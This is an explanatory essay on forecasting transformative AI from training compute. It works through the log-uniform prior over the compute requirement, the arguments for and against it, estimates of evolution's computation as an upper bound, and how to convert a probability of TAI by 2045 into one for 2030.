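# Priors over the training compute needed for transformative AI, and what they imply for shorter horizons

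## The question and the quantities it needs

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Some forecasters predict when it will arrive by estimating how much computation would be enough to train it, then projecting when someone will be able to afford that much. Nobody knows the required amount to within a factor of a thousand, so forecasters spread probability over a wide range of values. The shape of that distribution largely determines what a given probability of TAI by a distant date implies about its probability in the next few years.

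Suppose that at the end of 2026 a planner puts the chance of TAI by the end of 2045 at 50%, and needs to work out what that implies for the end of 2030. If TAI is equally likely to arrive in each of the nineteen years, the chance by the end of 2030 is 4/19 of 50%, or about 11%. The planner could instead assume that TAI is equally likely to arrive during each tenfold increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Suppose that this computation grows a thousandfold by the end of 2030 and then, as money and chips run short, only another thousandfold over the next fifteen years. Three of the six tenfold increases come before the end of 2030, so the chance is 25%. Both figures are consistent with the same forecast for 2045, but the difference between them could determine whether the planner finds the chance acceptable.

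The date in a forecast of this kind is called its horizon. Converting a forecast with a late horizon into one with an early horizon requires a definition of the event, a unit for the computation and a little probability theory.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) loosely defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which can be met in any of three ways. AI qualifies if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do the work behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world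 wages, for roughly what people would cost. The third way is for an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to become the main driver of such a transition.

Readers tended to think "transformative AI" meant a smaller change than intended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the intended size. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Muehlhauser added that developments in AI might lock in such an outcome before the world has felt most of it, much as the industrial revolution may have become all but inevitable by 1810. So even if a forecast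 of TAI by 2045 is correct, the world may not yet be transformed by then.

Later forecasters adjusted the term to suit their models. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known forecast of this kind, asked about a single trained model that, run in many copies, would change the world as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in 2023, defines TAI by measurable outcomes. TAI arrives in the first year in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous peak, or fewer than one billion humans remain alive. The population condition covers catastrophes that never show up as growth. The gross world product condition is met only once AI is deployed and raises output, so for the same technology it should give a later date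 than Cotra's definition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though its definition varies too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, lists eight definitions, including TAI. They range from systems that perform most economically valuable work at human level to systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for AI near the top of that range, which would match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

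Either AGI or TAI could exist without the other. Karnofsky meant TAI to be mostly the more inclusive term, because an AI that only generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify, even if it couldn't do much else that people do. A company could also build AGI well before the economy changes. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when social transformation begins. They note that in American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, though software spreads faster than electric motors did.

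The wording of the question can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the full automation of labour by 2116. Rescaling a 50% probability to 11% or 25% for an earlier year leaves the definition unchanged, so the new figure is no clearer than the original.

### Training compute

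A model acquires its abilities through training, which Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, likens to a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a speech-recognition model takes in a recording and outputs a guess at the words, the training procedure supplies the right answer, and the cycle repeats millions of times. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in the training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations performed per second.

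Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that of GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, at nearly 10^27. According to Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would take almost 8,000 years to match the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, and 100,000 of them would take about a month.

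Numbers of this size are easier to handle as powers of ten. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 25.3 and GPT-6 Astra is just below 27, a gap of about 1.7 OOMs. GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's series, from 2018, is at 19.3.

Counting operations alone understates progress, because researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved roughly every nine months. At that pace, better algorithms alone would cut the compute needed by one OOM every two and a half years. The estimate is very uncertain, and it probably overstates algorithmic progress in general, since some of the improvements help with ImageNet and little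 else.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If a later year's algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2023 algorithms needed, a run of 10^28 FLOP in that year amounts to 10^29 FLOP of effective compute in 2023 terms. Estimates need to state their reference year, because a task that takes 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms would have taken more with 2020 algorithms. Forecasts that look far apart are sometimes closer once converted to the same reference year.

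### Priors and probabilities by a date

A prior is a probability distribution that someone holds before considering a given body of evidence. Forecasters differ in which evidence they leave out. In 2021 Open Philanthropy published a prior for AGI that excludes all judgements about how far the field has come and which steps remain. It uses only the inputs to research (the years spent, the number of researchers and the compute used) and the fact that nobody has succeeded so far. Anyone with views on the field's progress or the remaining steps can then update it.

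Forecasters usually report the cumulative probability that an event will have happened by a given date. In May 2023, Epoch AI published Matthew Barnett's personal estimates for TAI under the 130% definition: 18% before 2030, 50% before 2045 and 78% before 2100. Cumulative probabilities cannot fall as the date gets later, and they need not reach 100%.

The conversion fraction is the probability that TAI arrives before 2030, given that it arrives before 2045. Any TAI that arrives before 2030 also arrives before 2045, so the fraction is the 18% probability for 2030 divided by the 50% probability for 2045, which is 36%. Multiplying the later probability by this fraction gives the earlier one. If the probability were spread evenly over time, the fraction would be 31%. The two figures are close partly by luck, because Barnett gave TAI only about a 1% chance of arriving within four years and so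 placed nearly all of the 18% between mid-2027 and the end of 2029.

If TAI has not arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving before 2045 drops from 50% to 39%, even without other evidence. The original probability was 82% that TAI would not arrive by 2030 and 32% that it would arrive between 2030 and 2045, and 32/82 is about 39%.

### Requirement and path

Compute-based forecasts disagree about a great deal, but they share a structure with two parts. One is the compute requirement, the unknown amount of training compute that would suffice for TAI with the algorithms of a stated year. The other is the compute path, the projected effective compute of the largest training run at each date. Write both in powers of ten, R for the requirement and x(t) for the path at time t. Enough compute for TAI is available once the path has reached the requirement, so that

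P(TAI by t) = P(R ≤ x(t)).

The right-hand side is the share of the requirement distribution that the path has passed by time t. Barnett's own distribution centres on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three OOMs. If it is a bell curve over powers of ten, a path that has reached 10^29 FLOP has passed 16% of it, a path at 10^32 has passed half, and a path at 10^35 has passed 84%. Dates enter only when the forecaster says in which year the largest run will reach 10^29 FLOP in 2023 terms, so two people with the same view of the requirement can give very different probabilities for 2030 because they disagree about budgets and chips.

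The path is the product of three trends: what a developer will spend on one run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how far algorithms have improved since the reference year. Their base-10 logarithms add. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the price Epoch AI used in 2023, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as in the reference year, x is 9 + 17.6 + 1, or 27.6. An interactive forecasting model from Epoch AI takes these three trends and the requirement distribution as adjustable inputs. Cotra's report, as Epoch AI summarises it, likewise splits the question into the requirement with 2020 algorithms and the affordability of meeting it. Some forecasters instead let algorithmic progress lower the requirement each year and count only physical operations in the path. This gives the same probabilities as long as they count the gain only once.

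Even with enough compute, developers need data and time to solve the problems that arise before they can build TAI, and governments may intervene. Barnett expected TAI within about 15 years if no regulation, war or other disaster delayed it, and moved the median to about 20 years after allowing for such delays and for the chance that the model was wrong. Cotra thought the compute calculation alone overstates the probability of TAI at early dates, when unforeseen bottlenecks matter most, and understates it at late dates, when researchers may have found other ways to build it.

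Forecasters chose compute as their measure partly because it is convenient. It has a standard unit, unlike data and algorithms, and it has grown fairly steadily. By Epoch AI's count, the compute used to train the leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. The more important reason is that compute is linked to performance. Epoch AI points out that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on far more compute. Scaling laws, the empirical regularities that relate the size of a training run to a model's prediction error, then made the returns to further compute fairly predictable. They also suggest that data is less of a constraint than compute. Training compute is proportional to the size of the model times the amount of training data, and the most efficient runs increase both at about the same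 rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much data. Critics doubt that these reasons make compute the right basis for forecasts.

Forecasters have to use a prior for the compute requirement because nobody has yet trained a TAI system. They have much better evidence for the path of available compute, which they can check every year against prices, budgets and actual training runs.

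## The log-uniform prior and whether ignorance justifies it

Suppose a forecaster knows that about 10^23 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, is too little to train TAI, and that 10^43 FLOP, a high estimate of the computation evolution used to produce humans, would be enough. These figures are 20 OOMs apart. The log-uniform prior gives each OOM a 5% chance of containing the requirement, so the forecaster assigns a 20% chance that the next four OOMs will be enough and a 50% chance that the next ten will.

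Supporters defend the log-uniform prior as a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the two bounds. Critics doubt that ignorance justifies any particular distribution, and many also doubt that the amount of compute evolution used is relevant to how much engineers will need.

### The definition

Let R again stand for the requirement written as a power of ten. The prior has three inputs. The lower bound a is the largest power of ten that the forecaster is confident falls short, the upper bound b is one that would very probably suffice, and w is the probability that R lies between them. The density is constant between a and b, at w/(b − a) per OOM, and the remaining probability, 1 − w, lies above b. For any r between a and b,

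P(R ≤ r) = w(r − a)/(b − a).

In the opening example, a is 23, b is 43 and w is 100%. If the forecaster lowers w to 90%, each OOM between a and b gets 4.5%, the next four together get 18%, and the median requirement rises from 10^33 to about 10^34 FLOP. The formula doesn't specify how the remaining 10% is distributed above b, but this hardly matters while the largest training runs are many OOMs below b.

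The value of w depends on what "enough" means. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review from a 2023 mentorship programme, quotes the claim Cotra commits to. She thinks it likely that researchers could train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using 2020 algorithms and an amount of computation between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. Someone who thinks this unlikely should choose a small w, and the prior then implies little about dates.

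A common variant takes b from Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation, 10^41 FLOP, and sets w at 85%. Each of the eighteen OOMs above 10^23 then gets a little under 5%, and the lowest five together get almost a quarter of the total probability. People who use this spread treat it as a first approximation and adjust it for whatever else they know.

An OOM of effective compute uses up the same share of the distribution whether it comes from larger budgets, cheaper chips or better algorithms.

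### Why ignorance might favour logarithms

Spreading probability evenly over the amount of computation, rather than over its order of magnitude, is a poor way to express ignorance, though it may seem more natural. Between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, such a prior puts 90% of the probability above 10^42 FLOP and gives a one in ten billion chance that 10^33 FLOP is enough. A forecaster who adopted it would be almost certain that TAI needs about as much computation as evolution did, despite claiming no knowledge of the requirement.

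The formal argument for logarithms starts from the choice of units. One forecaster counts the requirement in FLOP and another counts it in units of c FLOP each. If neither knows anything about the scale of the answer, both should use the same density function f for the number they are trying to guess. Converting the first forecaster's density into the second's units gives c·f(cy), so consistency requires

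f(y) = c·f(cy) for every c.

Setting y to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, which is the log-uniform prior. The density must be inversely proportional to the amount of compute, so the probability of any interval depends only on the ratio of its endpoints. For example, the interval from 10^23 to 10^24 is as probable as the interval from 10^40 to 10^41.

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys recommended this density in the 1930s for unknown positive quantities such as the size of a measurement error. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes later derived it from the argument about units. In the late 1970s, the Spanish statistician José Bernardo introduced reference priors, which are chosen so that the data add as much information as possible. For a quantity that only sets the scale of the data, the reference prior has this same form.

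Bernardo's argument does not apply well to TAI. A reference prior depends on a statistical model of the data that will follow, and forecasters have no sample of transformative systems and no agreed model of how such a sample would be generated. That leaves the argument about units, which depends on the forecaster having no idea of the scale.

The argument about units also applies to every OOM, however large or small. Without bounds, there are infinitely many OOMs in each direction, and no distribution can give them all the same positive probability. The forecaster therefore has to cut the range off at both ends, and the argument doesn't determine where.

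Finding an upper bound doesn't make a distribution even either; the evenness has to come from the initial ignorance. One defence of the even spread imagines a person who is guessing how many tons of material a planned local bridge will take, and who then learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. It correctly says the person should discard all the larger guesses and scale up the rest, rather than pile the discarded probability just below the new limit, so small totals become more likely as well. But scaling up preserves the relative probabilities of what remains. If somebody had put 20% on the next six OOMs, 40% on the six after that and 40% on everything higher, ruling out the highest range would leave 33% on the first range and 67% on the second.

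### Whether the cost of one method bears on another

In the debate over Cotra's report, defenders of the log-uniform prior accept that if 10^43 FLOP would be enough for AGI and 10^23 would not, then, everything else being equal, one should guess a 50% chance that 10^33 would be enough. They would hold that guess until something better comes along. They also accept the near-term implication of a 20% chance that AGI is reachable within the next four orders of magnitude of compute, and regard even that crude figure as better than most people's estimates.

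Critics find this implausible as a claim about algorithms. Programmers often find ways to run an existing method with a tenth of the compute, so knowing how much a method needs helps predict whether a tenth would be enough. Ten-billion-fold reductions usually come from a different kind of algorithm, and the old method's compute is no guide to what that algorithm needs. On this view, a forecaster who learns that a brute-force rerun of evolution takes 10^43 operations knows no more about whether a cleverer method could take 10^30 than one who learns that the rerun takes 10^70.

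Defenders have replied by citing experience with standard problems in computer science, such as graph problems and finding values that satisfy many constraints. They say that when inputs are large enough to require this much computation, reductions from 10^40 to 10^30 operations are fairly routine, and one algorithm's running time is often a useful hint about that of a very different one. They add that even a very slow method shows that the problem can be solved.

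Simple cases show how far the logarithmic midpoint can be from the truth. Sorting twenty items by trying every possible order can take more than 10^18 attempts, whereas standard methods need fewer than a hundred comparisons. The logarithmic midpoint between twenty and 10^18 steps is several billion. By contrast, no method on an ordinary computer can find one marked item in an unsorted list much faster than checking the items one by one. So for a particular problem, the compute required may well be near one end of the range. A log-uniform prior represents the beliefs of someone who cannot tell which sort of problem building TAI is, and they should replace it as soon as they can tell.

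The critics are less convincing when they deny that the computation evolution used is an upper bound at all. They are right that neural networks could stop improving with scale and never reach AGI, even with as much computation as evolution used. But the compute requirement is the least that would suffice by any available method. If rerunning evolution would work at 10^43 FLOP, the requirement cannot be higher than that, even if neural networks never reach AGI.

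Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's whole method on similar lines, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. An anchor here is a quantity, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, that forecasters use to estimate how much training compute transformative AI needs. A bound can be informative even when it is a very poor estimate. Suppose somebody has no idea whether AGI is one year away or a thousand, and then learns that in some particular year a thousand dollars will buy as much computation as evolution performed. They now have good reason to give less weight to dates centuries after that year. Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of biological estimates, rejects the comparison because people and evolution use computation so differently. But that difference gives some reason to expect people to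 need less computation than evolution did, so it doesn't undermine the upper bound.

The critics do show that the even spread makes near-term probabilities depend on something that looks irrelevant. If the bound were 40 OOMs away instead of 20, each OOM would get 2.5% instead of 5%. A new estimate of how many worms were alive in the Cambrian period would then change the probability that a somewhat larger neural network is transformative. Defenders accept this, and halving the probability is admittedly a mild change when the bound has moved by 20 OOMs. It is also the correct change for a forecaster who knows only the bounds. A forecaster who has evidence about neural networks should rely on that evidence, and the bound should matter less and less.

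Critics have also tested the rule on problems that don't involve algorithms. Suppose a weak proof showed that interstellar travel was possible with fuel Y times as energy-dense as today's. The rule implies an even chance that √Y times would be enough, and critics ask whether that is reasonable. Defenders again say that it is a fair first guess, as it would be for the mass of an unknown object. In practice, an engineer would calculate how much energy the journey takes and wouldn't need the guess. Forecasters of TAI use it because they have no comparable calculation.

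### Brute force has a peak

The log-uniform prior describes any single method less well. Rerunning evolution by brute force would take some expected amount of compute, and the probability that it works should be concentrated around that amount. Suppose the estimate is 10^41 FLOP, with a normal distribution over orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of three. The chance that brute force would succeed with 10^25 FLOP is then less than one in ten million. Several percent would be far too high, because simulating evolution with ten or a hundred animals is not going to produce a human mind.

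Defenders of the even spread concede this. They intend the spread to cover every method at once, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would be better to list the possible methods, draw a peak for each and add the peaks together, as Cotra's report roughly does with its anchors, but the defenders worry that the list will be incomplete. If it omits the method that eventually works, the combined curve will have a gap at the amount of compute actually needed, and the forecaster will not know it is there.

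A sum of peaks is roughly flat only if the peaks are spread evenly across the range and are wide compared with the gaps between them. Those conditions depend on facts about research, so we can't assume they hold just because we are ignorant. The two approaches can differ a lot at the low end. Cotra put only 5% on her human-lifetime anchor, even after raising its compute estimate by three OOMs to account for what evolution built into the brain. The log-uniform prior gives the same region about 25%.

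Critics have also objected most strongly to the low end. They compare AI developers to a company that wants to build microscopic self-replicating robots and has a printer that can place individual atoms, but has no good idea of how to design such a robot. A thousand attempts would probably not be enough. Critics argue that three more OOMs of computation would likewise let a developer try a thousand training runs, each using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, but that this would be a poor substitute for knowing what is missing. Defenders accept the comparison but disagree about how much is missing. If existing methods already have most of what they need, a few more OOMs of scaling might supply the rest without any search over designs.

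The objection therefore defeats the log-uniform prior for any method whose training compute someone can estimate. The prior can still serve as a provisional guess for all methods together, but it becomes less justified as the list of plausible methods improves.

### The choice of scale

Philosophers have long objected that a prior meant to express ignorance depends on how one describes the unknown. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes of unknown size. Suppose their sides measure between one and three centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than two centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only 27% do. Length and volume describe the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing more about them has no reason to prefer either description.

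Taking logarithms solves this particular problem. A cube's volume is the third power of its side, so the logarithm of the volume is three times the logarithm of the side, and a distribution that is uniform over one logarithm is uniform over the other. Either way, 63% of the cubes have sides shorter than two centimetres. The same holds for training runs, because compute in the most efficient runs grows roughly as the square of model size, so twenty OOMs of compute correspond to ten OOMs of size. A log-uniform prior over model size therefore gives the same probabilities as a log-uniform prior over compute.

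Someone could still take the logarithm a second time and spread probability evenly over the logarithm of R. With bounds of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, this lowers the median requirement from 10^33 to about 10^31.4 FLOP and raises the probability that the requirement falls within the next four OOMs from 20% to 26%. The argument about units counts against this alternative, because the results change with the unit. Researchers sometimes measure training in petaflop/s-days, each about 10^20 FLOP. In that unit the bounds are 10^3 and 10^23, and the probability for the same four OOMs is just over 40%.

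Yet defenders of the log-uniform prior don't always stick to it. Suppose that 2^(2^100) operations would solve some problem and 2^(2^10) would not. The log-uniform prior puts the median near 2^(2^99), whose outer exponent of 99 is almost at the upper bound of 100. A guess nearer 2^(2^55), midway between the outer exponents, seems more sensible, as at least one prominent defender of the rule concedes. When the exponents themselves differ by many OOMs, it seems better to represent ignorance with a prior that is uniform over the logarithm of the exponent.

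The same inclination appears with less extreme numbers. Critics have argued that if a neural network with 10^11 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) falls short of AGI, one with 10^16 has a fair chance of reaching it, but that going from 10^26 to 10^31 is much less likely to succeed. Defenders have answered that unknown numbers are generally more likely to fall between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. But a log-uniform prior gives both ranges the same probability, because each spans five OOMs. A prior that is uniform over the logarithm of the logarithm makes the lower range about twice as likely. Both sides here favour a probability per OOM that declines at higher scales, whereas the log-uniform prior keeps it constant.

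Because the prior depends on the choice of scale, ignorance alone does not require it, which was the strongest claim in its favor. A forecaster also needs a reason to think that ratios of compute are what matter. Neural network scaling gives some support for this, since prediction error has tended to fall by a steady proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. But a forecaster who relies on this evidence about how AI works is no longer arguing from ignorance. In practice, taking a second logarithm of the FLOP count changes the four-OOM probability by only six percentage points, because the exponents 23 and 43 differ by less than a factor of two.

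### Where to put the bounds

All three inputs are open to dispute, but they don't matter equally. Changing the upper bound affects near-term probabilities only by changing the width of the range, while raising the lower bound can reduce them to zero. For example, one forecaster might start the range at 10^23 FLOP and give the first four OOMs a 20% chance, while another who starts at 10^27, because nothing smaller seems remotely sufficient, gives those same OOMs no chance.

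There are two reasons to extend the probability down to the largest training run so far. The first is that everything smaller has been tried, but this is only partly true. GPT-3 didn't transform the world, which shows that one design trained on one dataset was not enough, though someone might have used the same compute better. The second is that the human brain, on Cotra's figures, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP over thirty years, and training runs had come within about an OOM of that total by 2020. A person learns to do science with that much computation, plus whatever evolution built in, so it would be rash to exclude the OOMs just above it. This supports giving those OOMs some probability, but it doesn't show that they deserve exactly as much as the OOMs around 10^35.

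An abrupt change in probability at the upper bound of 10^43 FLOP is unrealistic, so the prior leaves some probability above b. Defenders argue that this remainder should be 10% at most. A larger one would imply that a giant technology company with 10^43 operations, billions of dollars and several years to work would still fail without the kind of idea that comes along once in a decade or more. Some people believe something close to this. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Jennifer Lin, a reviewer of Cotra's report, who can imagine that TAI will need a more efficient approach than deep learning and that the breakthroughs will take well over thirty years. Lowering w, the probability below b, from 90% to 50% on such grounds reduces the probability of every OOM below b by nearly half.

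None of these disputes counts against the log-uniform shape. But they mean that "5% per OOM" is a judgement about three numbers, and that two people with the same prior can disagree considerably about the next few years.

### Evolution as an upper bound

The upper bound has attracted more detailed criticism than the rest of the prior because it rests on a short calculation. Cotra assumed that animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds, that about 10^21 animals were alive at a time, and that the typical animal had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these numbers gives 10^41 FLOP.

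The calculation covers only brains. As Ahuja and Schmidt recount, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that brains evolve in response to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate those too. The Go-playing program AlphaGo similarly needed a simulated board as well as its neural network. Lin made the same point and added that a rerun would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored.

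How much compute simulating the environment adds depends on the level of detail. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much the hardware for two existing simulations would perform in a billion years. The totals were about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the video game Minecraft and about 4 × 10^29 FLOP for a model of the Earth's atmosphere. Both are negligible next to 10^41, but a single game world is not an adequate habitat for 10^21 worms.

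A fairer test is how much environmental detail a modest addition of compute would allow. The animals' brains account for 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Adding 40% for their surroundings, spread evenly over the Earth's surface, would provide nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10 m by 10 m square, somewhat more than Minecraft needs. If this much detail is enough, the environment barely affects the total. But each square holds around 200 million worms, which leaves about 4,000 FLOP per second for each worm's surroundings. Simulating a separate Minecraft world for every worm would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

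At the far extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating life atom by atom, since natural selection ultimately works on molecules of DNA. Allowing one operation per atom per second, for ten billion human bodies and a million times as much other matter, gives 10^60 FLOP over the period. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom is far too few, but they doubt that every atom in every body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

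Cotra expected the computation actually needed to simulate the environment to be manageable. Supplying text to a model takes almost no computation, and game-playing programs have tended to use about as much computation as the games they play. A designer could also be much less wasteful than nature. Animal populations grow to whatever size their habitat supports, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. In an artificial environment, a designer could test directly for the desired abilities.

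Ahuja and Schmidt tried to settle the question by finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up on that part of the problem after about fifteen hours. The attempt also changed what they were estimating, from how much computation evolution performed, which is a matter of natural history even if the figures are rough, to how much engineers would need to repeat the result. The upper bound depends on this second quantity, and estimating it means speculating about an experiment that nobody has run.

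Estimates of evolution's compute can also be checked against physical limits, without counting worms. Ege Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. At three kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, the Earth's budget would allow 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then subtracted about eleven orders of magnitude, because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems operate far above the minimum, most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is a hundred times warmer than three kelvin. That leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

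Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy efficiency of actual biology. They arrived at 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of the human body and 6 × 10^40 using that of the brain, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They consider these estimates conservative, since most organisms process information less efficiently than people do. The result depends heavily on how much of the Earth's energy one counts. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, the Earth's entire energy budget over a billion years would support about 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the same efficiency. The lower figures therefore hold only if a tiny share of that energy went into anything like computation. Like Cotra's estimate, they leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment, and a computer may need more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself consumed.

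Another problem is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here is weak evidence about the odds. Several of the steps may have been so improbable that a typical rerun would fail. Erdil, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson's model of how rarely civilisations arise, put the correction for this at no more than six OOMs. It is that small partly because running one simulation for longer helps much more than running many short ones side by side. The chance of completing six improbable steps in a row grows roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so a run about 2,000 times as long makes up for odds of one in 10^20. The correction may even be zero. Hanson's model spaces the improbable steps evenly through the Earth's history, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that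 matter for general intelligence developed within the past ten million years, as Erdil suspects, then their development included none of the improbable steps.

The table shows what these estimates do to the log-uniform prior, with the lower bound at 10^23 FLOP and w at 85%.

| Basis for the upper bound | Upper bound (FLOP) | Probability per OOM | Next four OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of the human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 | 4.9% | 20% |
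| Brains of all animals (Cotra) | 10^41 | 4.7% | 19% |
| Energy budget of the Earth (Erdil) | 10^45 | 3.9% | 15% |
| Brains of all animals, with the largest correction for luck | 10^47 | 3.5% | 14% |
| A game world for every worm | 5 × 10^48 | 3.3% | 13% |
| Every atom (Meandering Moose) | 10^60 | 2.3% | 9% |

Even if Cotra's estimate of evolution's compute is too low by a factor of a million, the chance that the next four OOMs are enough for transformative AI only falls from 19% to 14%. Halving that chance would require assuming an atom-by-atom simulation. The disputes about worms and sunlight matter far more to a forecaster who puts a peak of probability at evolution's compute and bases the timeline on when computers will reach it, because raising that peak by six OOMs can delay the forecast by decades.

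## Turning a probability by a late date into one by an earlier date

Someone who already has a probability for a late date can set aside most of the dispute over evolution's compute. If they give TAI an 80% chance by 2045, their probability for 2030 depends on how they spread that 80% over the compute that developers will add by 2045. The log-uniform prior spreads it evenly over the orders of magnitude, so the conversion needs only a forecast of training compute through 2045.

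### Deriving the conversion fraction

Let x0 be the power of ten that the largest training run has reached so far, somewhere between the bounds a and b. TAI has not arrived, so the requirement R must be above x0. The prior gave this a probability of

w(b − x0)/(b − a) + (1 − w).

The first term covers the part of the range that nobody has reached yet, and the second covers requirements above b.

By date t the path will have reached x(t). As long as x(t) is below b, TAI arrives by t if R lies between x0 and x(t), which had a prior probability of w(x(t) − x0)/(b − a). Dividing this by the expression above, and multiplying top and bottom by b − a, gives the probability for someone who knows that TAI has not arrived yet:

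P(TAI by t) = w(x(t) − x0) / [w(b − x0) + (1 − w)(b − a)].

In the common variant of the prior, a is 23, b is 41 and w is 85%. If the largest run is at 10^27 FLOP and the path reaches 10^29 by 2030 and 10^32 by 2045, the denominator is 0.85 × 14 + 0.15 × 18, or 14.6. The numerator is 0.85 × 5 for 2045 and 0.85 × 2 for 2030, so the probability is 29% by 2045 and 12% by 2030.

The date appears only in the numerator. Dividing the probability for an earlier date s by the probability for t therefore removes w and the whole denominator:

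P(TAI by s) / P(TAI by t) = (x(s) − x0) / (x(t) − x0).

This is the conversion fraction under the log-uniform prior. In the example it is 2/5, or 40%. Raising b to 45 and w to 90% lowers the two probabilities to 24% and 10% but leaves the fraction at 40%.

So the rule doesn't require the full prior, only a flat density between x0 and x(t), the range that developers will cover before the later date. The density below x0 no longer matters, and the density above x(t) affects only the late probability, which the forecaster supplies. A forecaster can therefore use the rule even if they think evolution is no evidence about AI.

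w may not cancel if the path passes b before the later date. If b were only 30 in the example, the path would reach the top of the range after three OOMs, two of them before 2030. The fraction would be 2/3 if there were no probability between b and the compute reached by the later date. Any probability there would have to be added to the total for the later date, and w would no longer cancel. For example, if a is 23, w is 90% and half of the remaining 10% lies between 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, the fraction is 59%.

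A sloping density also changes the result. Barnett's bell curve in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* rises from 10^27 FLOP to its centre at 10^32, so only 25% of the probability in that range falls in the first two OOMs. A commenter on the same work thought the most likely requirement was about four OOMs above GPT-4, or roughly 10^29 FLOP. Centring the curve there raises the fraction to 42%. The flat rule is therefore a good approximation for a bell curve that peaks near the middle of the range, but it overestimates the fraction for one that peaks at the far end.

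### A forecast for 2030 and 2045

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, projected in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that frontier training compute would grow about 3.55-fold a year while budgets kept rising and about 1.4-fold a year after that. In a mid-2025 discussion, he assigned probabilities for AGI along a similar path. He gave 30% to the next two orders of magnitude of growth in training compute, which he expected by about 2030, 50% to the next three, from 2030 to 2045, and 20% to later dates.

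His probability by 2045 is therefore 80%, and the fraction of it that falls before 2030 is 30/80, or 37.5%. The log-uniform rule gives a fraction of 2/5, or 40%, and so a 32% chance by 2030 instead of his 30%. Spreading the 80% evenly over the twenty years from 2025 gives a fraction of 5/20, or 25%, and so a 20% chance by 2030.

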